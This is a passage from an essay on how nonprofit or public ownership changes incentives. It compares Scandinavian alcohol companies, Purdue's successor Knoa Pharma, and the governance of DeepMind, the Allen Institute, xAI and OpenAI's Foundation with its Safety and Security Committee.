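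A second Norwegian law, in 1894, gave 65 per cent of the surplus to the state, 15 per cent to the town and 20 per cent to the earlier causes. It also let residents vote on whether their town should have a company. Women could take part, although they could not yet vote for parliament, whose electorate in 1900 was just under a fifth of the population, according to *Public Control*, a book of the period on the Scandinavian systems. Many towns voted to close their companies. The vote was probably a better safeguard than the new division of the money, because the residents who decided lived with the effects of drinking and received little of the surplus directly.

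### From rationing to a national monopoly

The company system removed the seller's reason to push spirits but did little to stop customers from buying too much. Some companies therefore began requiring buyers to hold certificates. They refused certificates to people who had been convicted of drunkenness or whose drinking had left them dependent on poor relief. They also withdrew certificates from buyers who misused spirits or exceeded the company's limit.

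Ivan Bratt, a Stockholm doctor, made this the basis of a full rationing system. *Sweden* describes how, from 1914, the Stockholm company limited the quantity of spirits each customer could buy every three months and required them to show a personal pass-book, the motbok. Rationing spread to the whole country by 1919. It appealed to politicians partly because it offered an alternative to prohibition, which voters rejected by only about 51 per cent to 49 in a 1922 referendum. By then the national treasury had replaced the towns as the main recipient of the companies' profits.

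Rationing limited the heaviest drinkers, but it was intrusive and unequal. Companies looked into applicants' income and conduct, usually gave women smaller rations than men, and generally refused married women their own pass-books. Some people bought their full ration because they were entitled to it, and either drank more than they otherwise would have or sold the surplus. The state ended rationing on 1 October 1955 and merged the local companies into a single state-owned retailer, Systembolaget. Sales of spirits and arrests for drunkenness then rose sharply, and the government responded by raising taxes on spirits. The increase suggests that rationing had held back some demand that the absence of a profit motive alone did not.

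Systembolaget is still the only chain of shops in Sweden that may sell drinks stronger than 3.5 per cent alcohol. In 2024 it made an operating profit of 331 million kronor on revenue of 39.4 billion, a margin of about 0.8 per cent. The state earns far more from alcohol taxes, which it would also collect if private shops sold the drinks. The shops' profits therefore give the treasury little reason to defend the monopoly, but the taxes still give it an interest in people buying alcohol.

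Public ownership did not end marketing either. From 1957 to 1985, Systembolaget's Operation Vin campaign encouraged customers to choose wine as a healthier alternative to brännvin. *The role of the state in consumer culture* describes it as an example of a state creating a new consumer culture. The campaign may have reduced the harm from spirits, but Systembolaget was promoting an alcoholic drink while aiming to limit drinking.

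### The states' objection to Purdue's first plan

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over its part in the American opioid epidemic. It has pleaded guilty to federal crimes twice (Knauth, 2026, *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor*). The members of the Sackler family who owned it were willing to give it up, but there was disagreement over who should own it next.

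In October 2020 Purdue and the Justice Department agreed that a trust would own Purdue's successor for the benefit of the public and direct the proceeds to state and local programmes against addiction. In return, the department would reduce its $2 billion forfeiture claim by up to $1.775 billion, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren. The reduction would be larger if the new company's expected value were higher.

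A week before the settlement became public, 25 state attorneys general (2020) asked the department to drop the idea. They argued that a business that had killed thousands of people "should not be associated with government". Under the plan, their states and cities would have received the proceeds of OxyContin sales while also regulating those sales. The attorneys general wanted private buyers to own the business, so that officials could enforce the law against it as impartially as against any other company. Bloomberg's *Purdue's Handover of Opioid Maker Should Be Nixed, State AGs Say* (2020) reports that they suggested following the example of Insys Therapeutics, another bankrupt opioid maker, which had auctioned its assets to raise money for victims.

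Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, also said in a statement that he expected Purdue's managers to try to stay in charge. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Katherine Clark (2020), members of Congress objected that the federal government was settling its own claim by making state and local governments responsible, indefinitely, for an opioid manufacturer. They rejected a comparison with the stakes the federal government took in companies in 2008, because it had taken on that burden itself.

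The plan's supporters replied that a continuing company could pay more towards treatment than a quick sale would raise, and could supply overdose-reversal medicines cheaply. This was a reasonable answer to the argument about money, but not to the one about law enforcement. A state that needs the income from a drug maker may hesitate to prosecute it, just as Gothenburg's council had reason to hesitate before closing public houses. But the attorneys general had no good answer to the risk that a private buyer would buy the business in the hope of selling more opioids.

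Purdue's 2021 plan did not resolve the conflict. Under the plan, the successor company, by then named Knoa Pharma, would have belonged to the National Opioid Abatement Trust, which was set up to pass money to governments. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in June 2024 for a different reason, holding that the bankruptcy court could not protect the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims.

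The next plan put an independent foundation between the governments and the company. Its disclosure statement stressed that the successor would be "a private company" under the same laws as other drug makers, as quoted in Chapter11Cases' *Purdue Pharma Revises Bankruptcy Plan Following Supreme Court Ruling*. This structure largely answers the objection to public ownership, but only partly the objection to public income, because the governments kept a claim on the company's cash.

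### Who controls Knoa Pharma

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York approved the new plan in November 2025 in its *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation*. Purdue closed and Knoa Pharma began operating on 1 May 2026.

The confirmed plan, filed by Purdue Pharma (2025), gives the Knoa Foundation all of the company's votes and economic rights. Like the nonprofit that holds the rights to Patagonia's profits, the foundation is a social-welfare organisation rather than a charity, so the American limit on private foundations' business holdings does not apply to it.

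The states that joined the settlement chose the foundation's first three trustees and the company's first board, with the consent of a committee representing governmental creditors. They had to consult Purdue and other creditors, and the Justice Department could observe the selection. When Purdue Pharma (2025) filed the plan that March, it said that creditors would "otherwise have no ongoing role" in the company's operations or governance. As the sole owner, the foundation would normally choose later directors. The states therefore had one chance to pick the people in charge and cannot easily replace them for making a decision the states disapprove of.

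Knoa Pharma (2026) announced that none of the trustees or the first four directors had worked with Purdue before. Paul Rothman, a former dean of medicine at Johns Hopkins University, chairs the foundation. Another trustee, David Saltzman, was once a director of the Hershey Trust Company. Tong's fear about Purdue's managers came true only briefly. Marc Kesselman, Purdue's former chief legal officer, ran Knoa as interim chief executive until July, when Michael Goettler, a former head of the drug company Viatris, replaced him and became the fifth director, according to Knoa Pharma (2026).

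The board must balance the interests of those who rely on the company to fund and provide help with the opioid crisis, the effective use of its assets against the crisis, and the interests of other people its conduct affects. Under the plan, the directors do not have to maximise sales or profits. As with a public benefit corporation, this allows them to be cautious but does not require much caution. The plan also protects directors and trustees from personal liability except for wilful misconduct, bad faith or fraud. The people overseeing opioid sales therefore have more protection than the trustee who winds up Purdue's remaining affairs, who can also be liable for gross negligence.

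The limits on marketing are much firmer. A court injunction bars Knoa from promoting opioids, lobbying, or using opioid sales to set employees' pay, according to the New York Attorney General (2025). A monitor, the former Montana governor Steve Bullock, checks that the company complies. He can ask for its books and records, must publish a report every quarter, and can go to the bankruptcy court. Knoa pays his fees but did not choose him, because he was already Purdue's monitor. He oversees compliance with the injunction, not the company's broader purpose. If the directors obeyed every marketing rule but neglected addiction treatment, the foundation would have to correct them.

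The directors may sell the business, subject to the foundation's oversight, whereas many Danish foundations' charters require them to keep control of their companies. Any buyer of the opioid business remains bound by the injunction and the plan's governance covenants, so the main protection against aggressive selling would remain in place even if the foundation no longer owned anything.

### Where Knoa's money goes

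Knoa started with $135 million in cash. Each year it divides the cash it can distribute between the foundation and governments. Of the governments' share, 96.7 per cent goes to a trust that pays for state and local remediation and 3.3 per cent to a trust for Native American tribes. In 2020 the attorneys general wanted to keep these same kinds of public bodies away from OxyContin revenue.

Their dependence is probably modest, because most of the settlement's $7.4 billion does not come from Knoa. Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, written by Purdue's lawyers, puts the Sacklers' contribution at up to $6.5 to $7 billion, including $1.5 billion paid when the plan took effect. The *Master Settlement Agreement* (2026) governs the family's payments and contains separate credit-support terms for its different branches. A state's instalments from the Sacklers don't increase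 if American doctors prescribe more OxyContin.

Massachusetts, whose attorney general signed the 2020 letter, expects about $105 million from the Purdue settlement. That is nearly a tenth of the roughly $1.1 billion the state is due from all opioid settlements by 2038, according to BINJ's *Just Say Knoa* (2026). Even if Knoa stopped paying altogether, the state would lose only a small part of that total. Gothenburg's council, by contrast, had come to use the company's surplus to keep ordinary taxes down.

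The foundation and the company depend on sales more directly. Knoa has promised to provide overdose-reversal drugs and medicines for opioid addiction at or below cost. It must pay for these drugs, its staff and its monitor from the cash it started with or from what it earns on other products, including OxyContin. In June 2026 Knoa was looking for partners to develop two experimental drugs, one for brain cancer and one for conditions including alcohol addiction, which it said could offer "substantial revenue opportunities" (Knoa Pharma, 2026). If either succeeds, the company could afford to sell fewer opioids, but that may take years and most experimental drugs fail.

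### What removing the profit motive changed

In both cases, the clearest change was in sales incentives. A Gothenburg manager no longer earned more by selling more brännvin, and Knoa's employees cannot earn bonuses for selling OxyContin. The halt in opioid promotion is harder to attribute to the change in ownership, because Purdue had operated under a voluntary injunction, overseen by a court-appointed monitor, since 2019, when the Sacklers still owned it. A privately owned company can therefore stop promoting opioids under court supervision, and the attorneys general could have attached the same conditions to a private sale.

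The foundation may still make the injunction more effective. An owner who profits from every prescription has a reason to look for gaps in the rules and ask a court to relax them. Knoa's trustees have no personal stake in sales, so they should have less reason to do either. After five months of operation, there is little evidence on whether they behave differently from private owners.

Changing the owner did not make OxyContin safer. The drug is addictive whoever makes it, but it relieves severe pain, so a responsible manufacturer cannot stop making it without harming some patients. The change also did not remove demand for opioids. When Purdue made OxyContin pills harder to crush in 2010, some people who had been misusing them moved to heroin. Illegally made fentanyl now causes most American opioid deaths, and Knoa's marketing rules have no effect on the people who sell it.

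Competitors can also take over the sales that a cautious company gives up, and a single cautious AI developer would face the same problem. Purdue made only about 3 per cent of the opioid pills sold in the United States between 2006 and 2012, although its pills were stronger than most. Three manufacturers of cheaper generic pills supplied the great majority. The Gothenburg company was better placed because the town gave it nearly all the local trade in spirits, but drinkers could still buy beer from hundreds of independent sellers. Knoa has no monopoly, so if it produced less than doctors prescribed, its competitors could probably supply the difference.

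## AI developers without an independent holder: DeepMind, the Allen Institute and xAI

DeepMind, the Allen Institute for AI and xAI each began with a stated public purpose, but none had a separate trust or foundation to protect that purpose from an owner or main funder. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and later refused its founders' requests for a separate legal structure. The Allen Institute is a nonprofit that has relied mostly on one donor and then on his estate. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a legal form with a public purpose in 2023 and dropped it the next year.

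### Google's purchase of DeepMind and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Press reports differ on what Google paid for the company. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, gives more than $500 million, while Tim Smith of Sifted gives $400 million.

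As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee its use of DeepMind's technology. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), it was never clear who sat on this board or what it could do. The Economist reported in 2019 that the board would own any AGI that DeepMind created.

That would have been a remarkable power, but probably a hard one to use, because Google chose DeepMind's directors as well as its own managers and so controlled both sides of any agreement between the two companies. Google has not published the terms, so the public cannot tell whether anyone else, such as the founders or the board's outside members, could sue to enforce them.

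Suitable overseers are also hard to find, because people who know enough about AI to oversee a developer often have their own plans for the technology. DeepMind ran into this problem with an early meeting of its safety board, held in 2015 at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who both soon backed OpenAI, a rival that started that December. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which describes him as angry that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard.

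### The talks about a separate legal structure

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more autonomy. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and The Verge and Singh summarise the story. The founders had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. They had also proposed a partial spin-out. Google replied that nonprofit status made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. Hassabis told employees on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations had failed.

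The nonprofit structure would have protected DeepMind more than a partial spin-out. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Google could no longer have chosen DeepMind's directors through its shares, sold the company or collected its profits. A partial spin-out would have brought in other investors, but Google would have stayed in charge unless it also gave up most of the votes.

Olson's account of the founders' reasoning relies on unnamed people familiar with the plans. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. The book therefore probably reflects his view of the dispute better than Google's. Citing the book, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Hoffman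 to pledge $1 billion to make DeepMind independent. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go.

Both accounts describe long negotiations that ended when Google refused, so this seems well established. DeepMind confirmed less: its spokesperson told The Verge only that it had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group", Google's parent company and its subsidiaries. That wording does not include any plan to leave the group.

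Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered roughly 18 months of DeepMind's losses at the 2019 rate of £477 million, or about $660 million, a year. An endowment with a payout rate of 4.5 per cent would have needed about $14.7 billion to cover them permanently. An independent DeepMind would therefore have needed large revenues of its own or a long commitment from a very rich backer, and Google was the most obvious candidate. If Google had paid year by year, DeepMind would still have depended on its money, even though Google could no longer outvote it.

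Google's refusal was also easy to defend commercially. Google had bought all of DeepMind and paid for years of losses, and its directors would have had to explain to shareholders why they were giving up control for nothing. The founders had much more bargaining power in 2014, when they could still have refused to sell. After the sale, their main threat was to resign, which would have meant leaving the company's research behind.

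When the talks ended, Google gave oversight of DeepMind's future work to its Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives. Such a council can stop a careless project but is much less likely to stop one that Google's leaders want, because its members work for them.

### DeepMind inside Google

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an effort to keep up with competitors. DeepMind's accounts for 2024 show that the British company carries out research for other companies in the group and relies on them to supply talent. These ties would make separating it from the group harder than in 2021.

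According to Singh, the founders had once drafted rules to keep DeepMind's AI out of autonomous weapons and surveillance. Google made a similar promise in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. It said it would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

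More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking the company to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned over the agreement in June. A group of London employees had begun campaigning for a union in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. Employees had to rely on publicity, resignation and collective bargaining because the 2018 promise was only a company policy, which Google could change without their consent.

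An independent holder might not have prevented the Pentagon agreement, since a trust or foundation with the power to stop such a contract may choose not to use it. Nolan reports that OpenAI, which has a nonprofit parent, signed a similar agreement, while Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that the lab was losing independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and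 research autonomy.

The Fortune article *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that engineers feared the "longstanding firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Researchers' freedom to choose their projects has always depended on Google's consent, because the founders failed to get a legal structure that would have secured it. Google may well leave that freedom in place for years.

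Google's ownership has also protected DeepMind from pressure to earn money quickly, because Google's cash let researchers work for years on problems with no immediate revenue. When Axios asked Hassabis whether he felt pressure to make money through advertising, he said that DeepMind felt no immediate need for "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI, by contrast, was testing advertisements and projecting a $14 billion loss for 2026. An endowment of a few billion dollars would not have protected DeepMind from this pressure as well as a rich owner did.

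Google's ownership did not free DeepMind from competition. By August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates, and one engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up. Pichai wrote to staff that Google had to "accelerate" its work. An owner with plenty of cash can be patient, but may still push for speed when it thinks it is losing.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Axios reported that he told the New York Times the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Dean will have more freedom than he had inside Google, but Google will still have some influence because it will invest in the company and supply its cloud computing.

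### The Allen Institute's funding

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. Since his death in 2018, it has relied heavily on grants from his estate, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF*. In February 2026, Ai2's website listed his sister Jody Allen, the trustee of the Paul G. Allen Trust, as a member of the institute's board. Through her, the institute's main funder also has a say in how it is run.

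The size of the estate's annual support is uncertain. LabIndex's *Ai2*, an unsourced directory entry, puts the institute's budget at more than $100 million a year and values the estate's foundation at $3.1 billion. Endowing a budget of $100 million a year would take about $2.2 billion. The estate may be rich enough to do that, but it also has other causes to support.

The Fund for Science and Technology, a new foundation created by Allen's estate, plans to support some of those causes. *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants* (Halverson) reports that it will give at least $500 million over four years, or about $125 million a year. The fund says Allen directed it to work on bioscience, the environment and AI. If Ai2 needed $100 million a year from this fund alone, little would be left for the other two fields.

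Ai2 gained a second major source of support in 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, and the chip maker Nvidia committed $152 million in money and infrastructure over five years for open AI models for scientific research. This averages about $30 million a year, or slightly less than a third of a $100 million budget. Ai2 had spent little of the federal money by the end of that year. Its audit, reproduced in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407615* (2026), records only $2.33 million spent in 2025 from all federal agencies.

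The new support should make Ai2 less dependent on the estate, but each additional funder has its own interests. The federal government can use research grants to apply political pressure, as it did with Harvard, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need. Ai2 said in its announcement that the project would "help ensure America's leadership in AI", an aim that suits both funders. This is weak evidence of influence, since the institute's leaders may have had that aim anyway. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is also funding the institute's work on a new generation of climate models, according to Ai2.

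Ai2 has continued to train and release models, recently including one for satellite images. It releases its OLMo language models with their training data, code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Publishing everything protects this work in a way that money cannot, because researchers can keep using a published model even if a funder later closes the institute. However, Ai2 could not recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

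### How a single donor differs from an owner

A donor that supplies most of an organization's budget has much the same financial power as an owner. Ai2 could resist the estate more easily if it had its own endowment or enough other funders to survive without the estate's money.

A charitable donor usually lacks an owner's reasons to push for sales. Allen's estate receives no dividends from Ai2 and cannot sell it to a competitor. The state attorney general can also step in if Ai2 stops using its assets for charity. Jody Allen's board seat gives her influence over decisions, but not the power Google has to absorb a research lab into a commercial division.

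Allen's death probably made the institute's funding more predictable, because he can no longer change his mind and a trustee has to follow his instructions. But those instructions may suit a later period badly, and a trustee with discretion can still move money to another cause. On balance, a single donor seems to threaten an institute's purpose less than an owner does, but its budget just as much.

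The donor model is also hard to extend to a frontier developer. DeepMind's loss in 2019 was more than six times LabIndex's minimum figure for Ai2's budget, and the cost of training leading models has risen greatly since then. Very few philanthropists could cover such costs every year, and a developer that found one would depend almost completely on that person.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

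Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental effects every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

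By 9 May 2024, xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its public mission. xAI did not announce the change. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation, and the company's lawyers still described it as one in a lawsuit. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. xAI did not restore the status when it merged with Musk's social media company, X, in 2025, and it has since become part of SpaceX.

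A public purpose of this kind binds a company's directors, but shareholders can vote to remove it. If removal requires two-thirds of the votes, an owner with 70 per cent can do it alone, while an owner with 60 per cent needs support from other investors. Delaware dropped its two-thirds requirement in 2020, so a simple majority is now normally enough there. A controlling owner can also keep the purpose and replace directors who object.

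The legal purpose does give a controlling owner some freedom. If Musk had wanted xAI to give up profit for safety, its benefit status would have helped the directors defend that choice against other shareholders. But the status could not force him to choose safety, because he could remove it whenever it became inconvenient. To restrain him, the company would have had to require another party's consent, such as that of a trust holding a control share with a veto over charter changes. The irrevocable gifts that create Danish foundations have a similar effect.

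A duty to publicise the change in advance would have been a weaker safeguard, but it would have let investors and employees object before the change took effect. Without it, they may have relied for more than a year on a commitment that no longer existed.

Losing its benefit status may have made little difference to how xAI behaved. After May 2024, the company began running gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and residents complained about air pollution. Benefit status would not have let those residents sue the directors, but environmental law gave them a more direct way to challenge the turbines, regardless of the purpose in xAI's charter.

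## OpenAI's nonprofit and its control of the company

DeepMind's founders wanted a nonprofit structure but could not get one from Google. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit kept legal control when it created a company to raise money in 2019. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has held about a quarter of the company's equity and a separate share that gives it control. The foundation is far richer than it was in 2023, but outsiders know little about how it uses its powers.

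### A charity funded by pledges

When OpenAI applied for tax-exempt status in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with businesses, and it promised to make its research freely available, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. Its assets included a $10 million loan from Altman, one of its four founding directors. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw nothing improper in OpenAI's later change of plan, since it had reported the change on its tax returns.

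The founders announced in December 2015 that Elon Musk, Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion. A pledge protects an institution much less than an endowment does, because the donor still has the money. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total. Musk left the board in February 2018, after the founders argued over who would control the organisation.

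Even the full $1 billion would have been a small endowment for this purpose. At a payout rate of 4.5 per cent, it would have produced $45 million a year. OpenAI spent $51 million in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Its leaders already expected to need billions of dollars for computing.

### The company with capped returns

In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit company that could sell stakes to investors and award them to staff, with a limit on what each investor could earn. If an investor put in an amount I with a cap of m times that amount, and the stake earned V in total, the money would divide as follows:

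Investor receives the smaller of V and mI, and the nonprofit receives any excess

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (m = 100), so $10 million could earn up to $1 billion. The Gothenburg companies' cap of 5 or 6 per cent took away shareholders' reason to want higher sales, but OpenAI's cap was far too high to do that. It would have mattered only if the company became extraordinarily profitable, in which case most of the gains would have gone to the nonprofit.

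The nonprofit's board managed the company, and investors did not elect any of the directors. OpenAI said that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and that those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both funding and the data centres where it trained its models.

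### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board consisted of Altman, two other OpenAI executives (Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three people from outside the company. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned. They did not need the investors' consent and told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement.

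Legally, this was a simple exercise of the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive. In practice, three groups could make it unworkable:

- Employees held equity and were about to sell some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.
- Investors, who had no votes, pressed the directors to reverse their decision.
- Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

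More than 700 of about 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Some had reasons besides money, such as loyalty to Altman or anger that the directors would not explain themselves. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

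The directors had the legal power to refuse, because they owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. But the staff would have continued much the same research at Microsoft, an ordinary listed company that already had a licence to OpenAI's existing models. Refusing would therefore probably have moved the work out of the nonprofit's control. An endowment could have paid salaries if Microsoft had withdrawn its money, but it could not have kept the employees from leaving.

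The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The review found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, not from concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

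Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, trust and safety are less distinct than the summary suggests, because part-time directors rely largely on managers for the information they need to judge safety. But the directors did not claim to be stopping a dangerous product. The episode is good evidence that staff and investors could reverse the dismissal of a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to block an unsafe model.

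### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The company would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already reviewing OpenAI's plans. After discussions with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

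OpenAI still wanted to remove the caps on returns, which it said made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". It described the public benefit corporation as the standard form for such companies and gave xAI as an example, although xAI had quietly dropped that status a year earlier. When critics petitioned California's attorney general to intervene, OpenAI (2025) replied that many of their legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

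*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, compares the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome. The table below gives the main differences.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of mission over profit | In all decisions | None | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | Votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
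| Special role in governing AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | About 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a warrant |

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 per cent a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers and never disclosed all the old caps, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the nonprofit gained or lost. It probably gained if OpenAI becomes a large but normal company, but it may have given up a great deal if OpenAI earns trillions of dollars from AGI, the outcome the founders designed the caps for.

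Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 per cent. It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's services, according to Fortune (2025). The restructuring therefore did little to reduce the practical influence Microsoft had in 2023.

### Class N and the choice of directors

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds this stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors. These vetoes protect the Foundation's control from dilution when the company raises money.

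The Foundation's Class N shares are separate from its 26 per cent stake, so it can sell its ordinary shares and still appoint the board, an option Wellcome's trustees did not have. A duty to diversify might one day require such a sale. The Foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N shares, and no investor controls that decision.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. Shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation holds a fraction f of the votes and opposes a removal, the share of all other votes needed to carry it is:

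(2/3) / (1 − f)

If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's share of the votes, f, is 0.26, and the other shareholders need 90 per cent of the remaining votes to remove a director. They would need 77 per cent if the Foundation sold half its shares, and 67 per cent if it sold them all. Selling stock would make the directors somewhat easier to remove. Shareholders could remove a director for being cautious, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

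A more serious weakness is that the Foundation's directors largely supervise themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that in early September 2026 every Foundation director except one also sat on the company's board. A Foundation director who thought the company's board had made a bad mistake would usually have to admit to sharing in it. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

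To limit the problem, the attorneys general required a majority of the company's directors to be independent, although the company's own board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation also seems to rely on the company for legal work, since a deputy general counsel of an OpenAI operating company signed the California agreement on the nonprofit's behalf.

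### The Safety and Security Committee

The company's charter forbids its directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the duty of directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation, who must balance those interests against the public benefit. The rule also lets directors delay a product over safety or security concerns without having to justify the lost profit.

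The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees how the company develops and releases models. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require changes "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

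A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives the committee what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how broadly it interprets safety and security. Releasing a new model presumably counts, but it is less clear whether a military contract or a lobbying campaign does.

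Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The attorneys general had given the Foundation until late October to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board, and his appointment met that requirement.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, stressing that these estimates were subjective. He also said that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. At least one member of the committee has said publicly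 that slowing development may be necessary, although his presence does not show that the committee will use its powers.

The best evidence that the committee has any effect is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long, and requests that managers readily accept are a weak test of the nonprofit's control.

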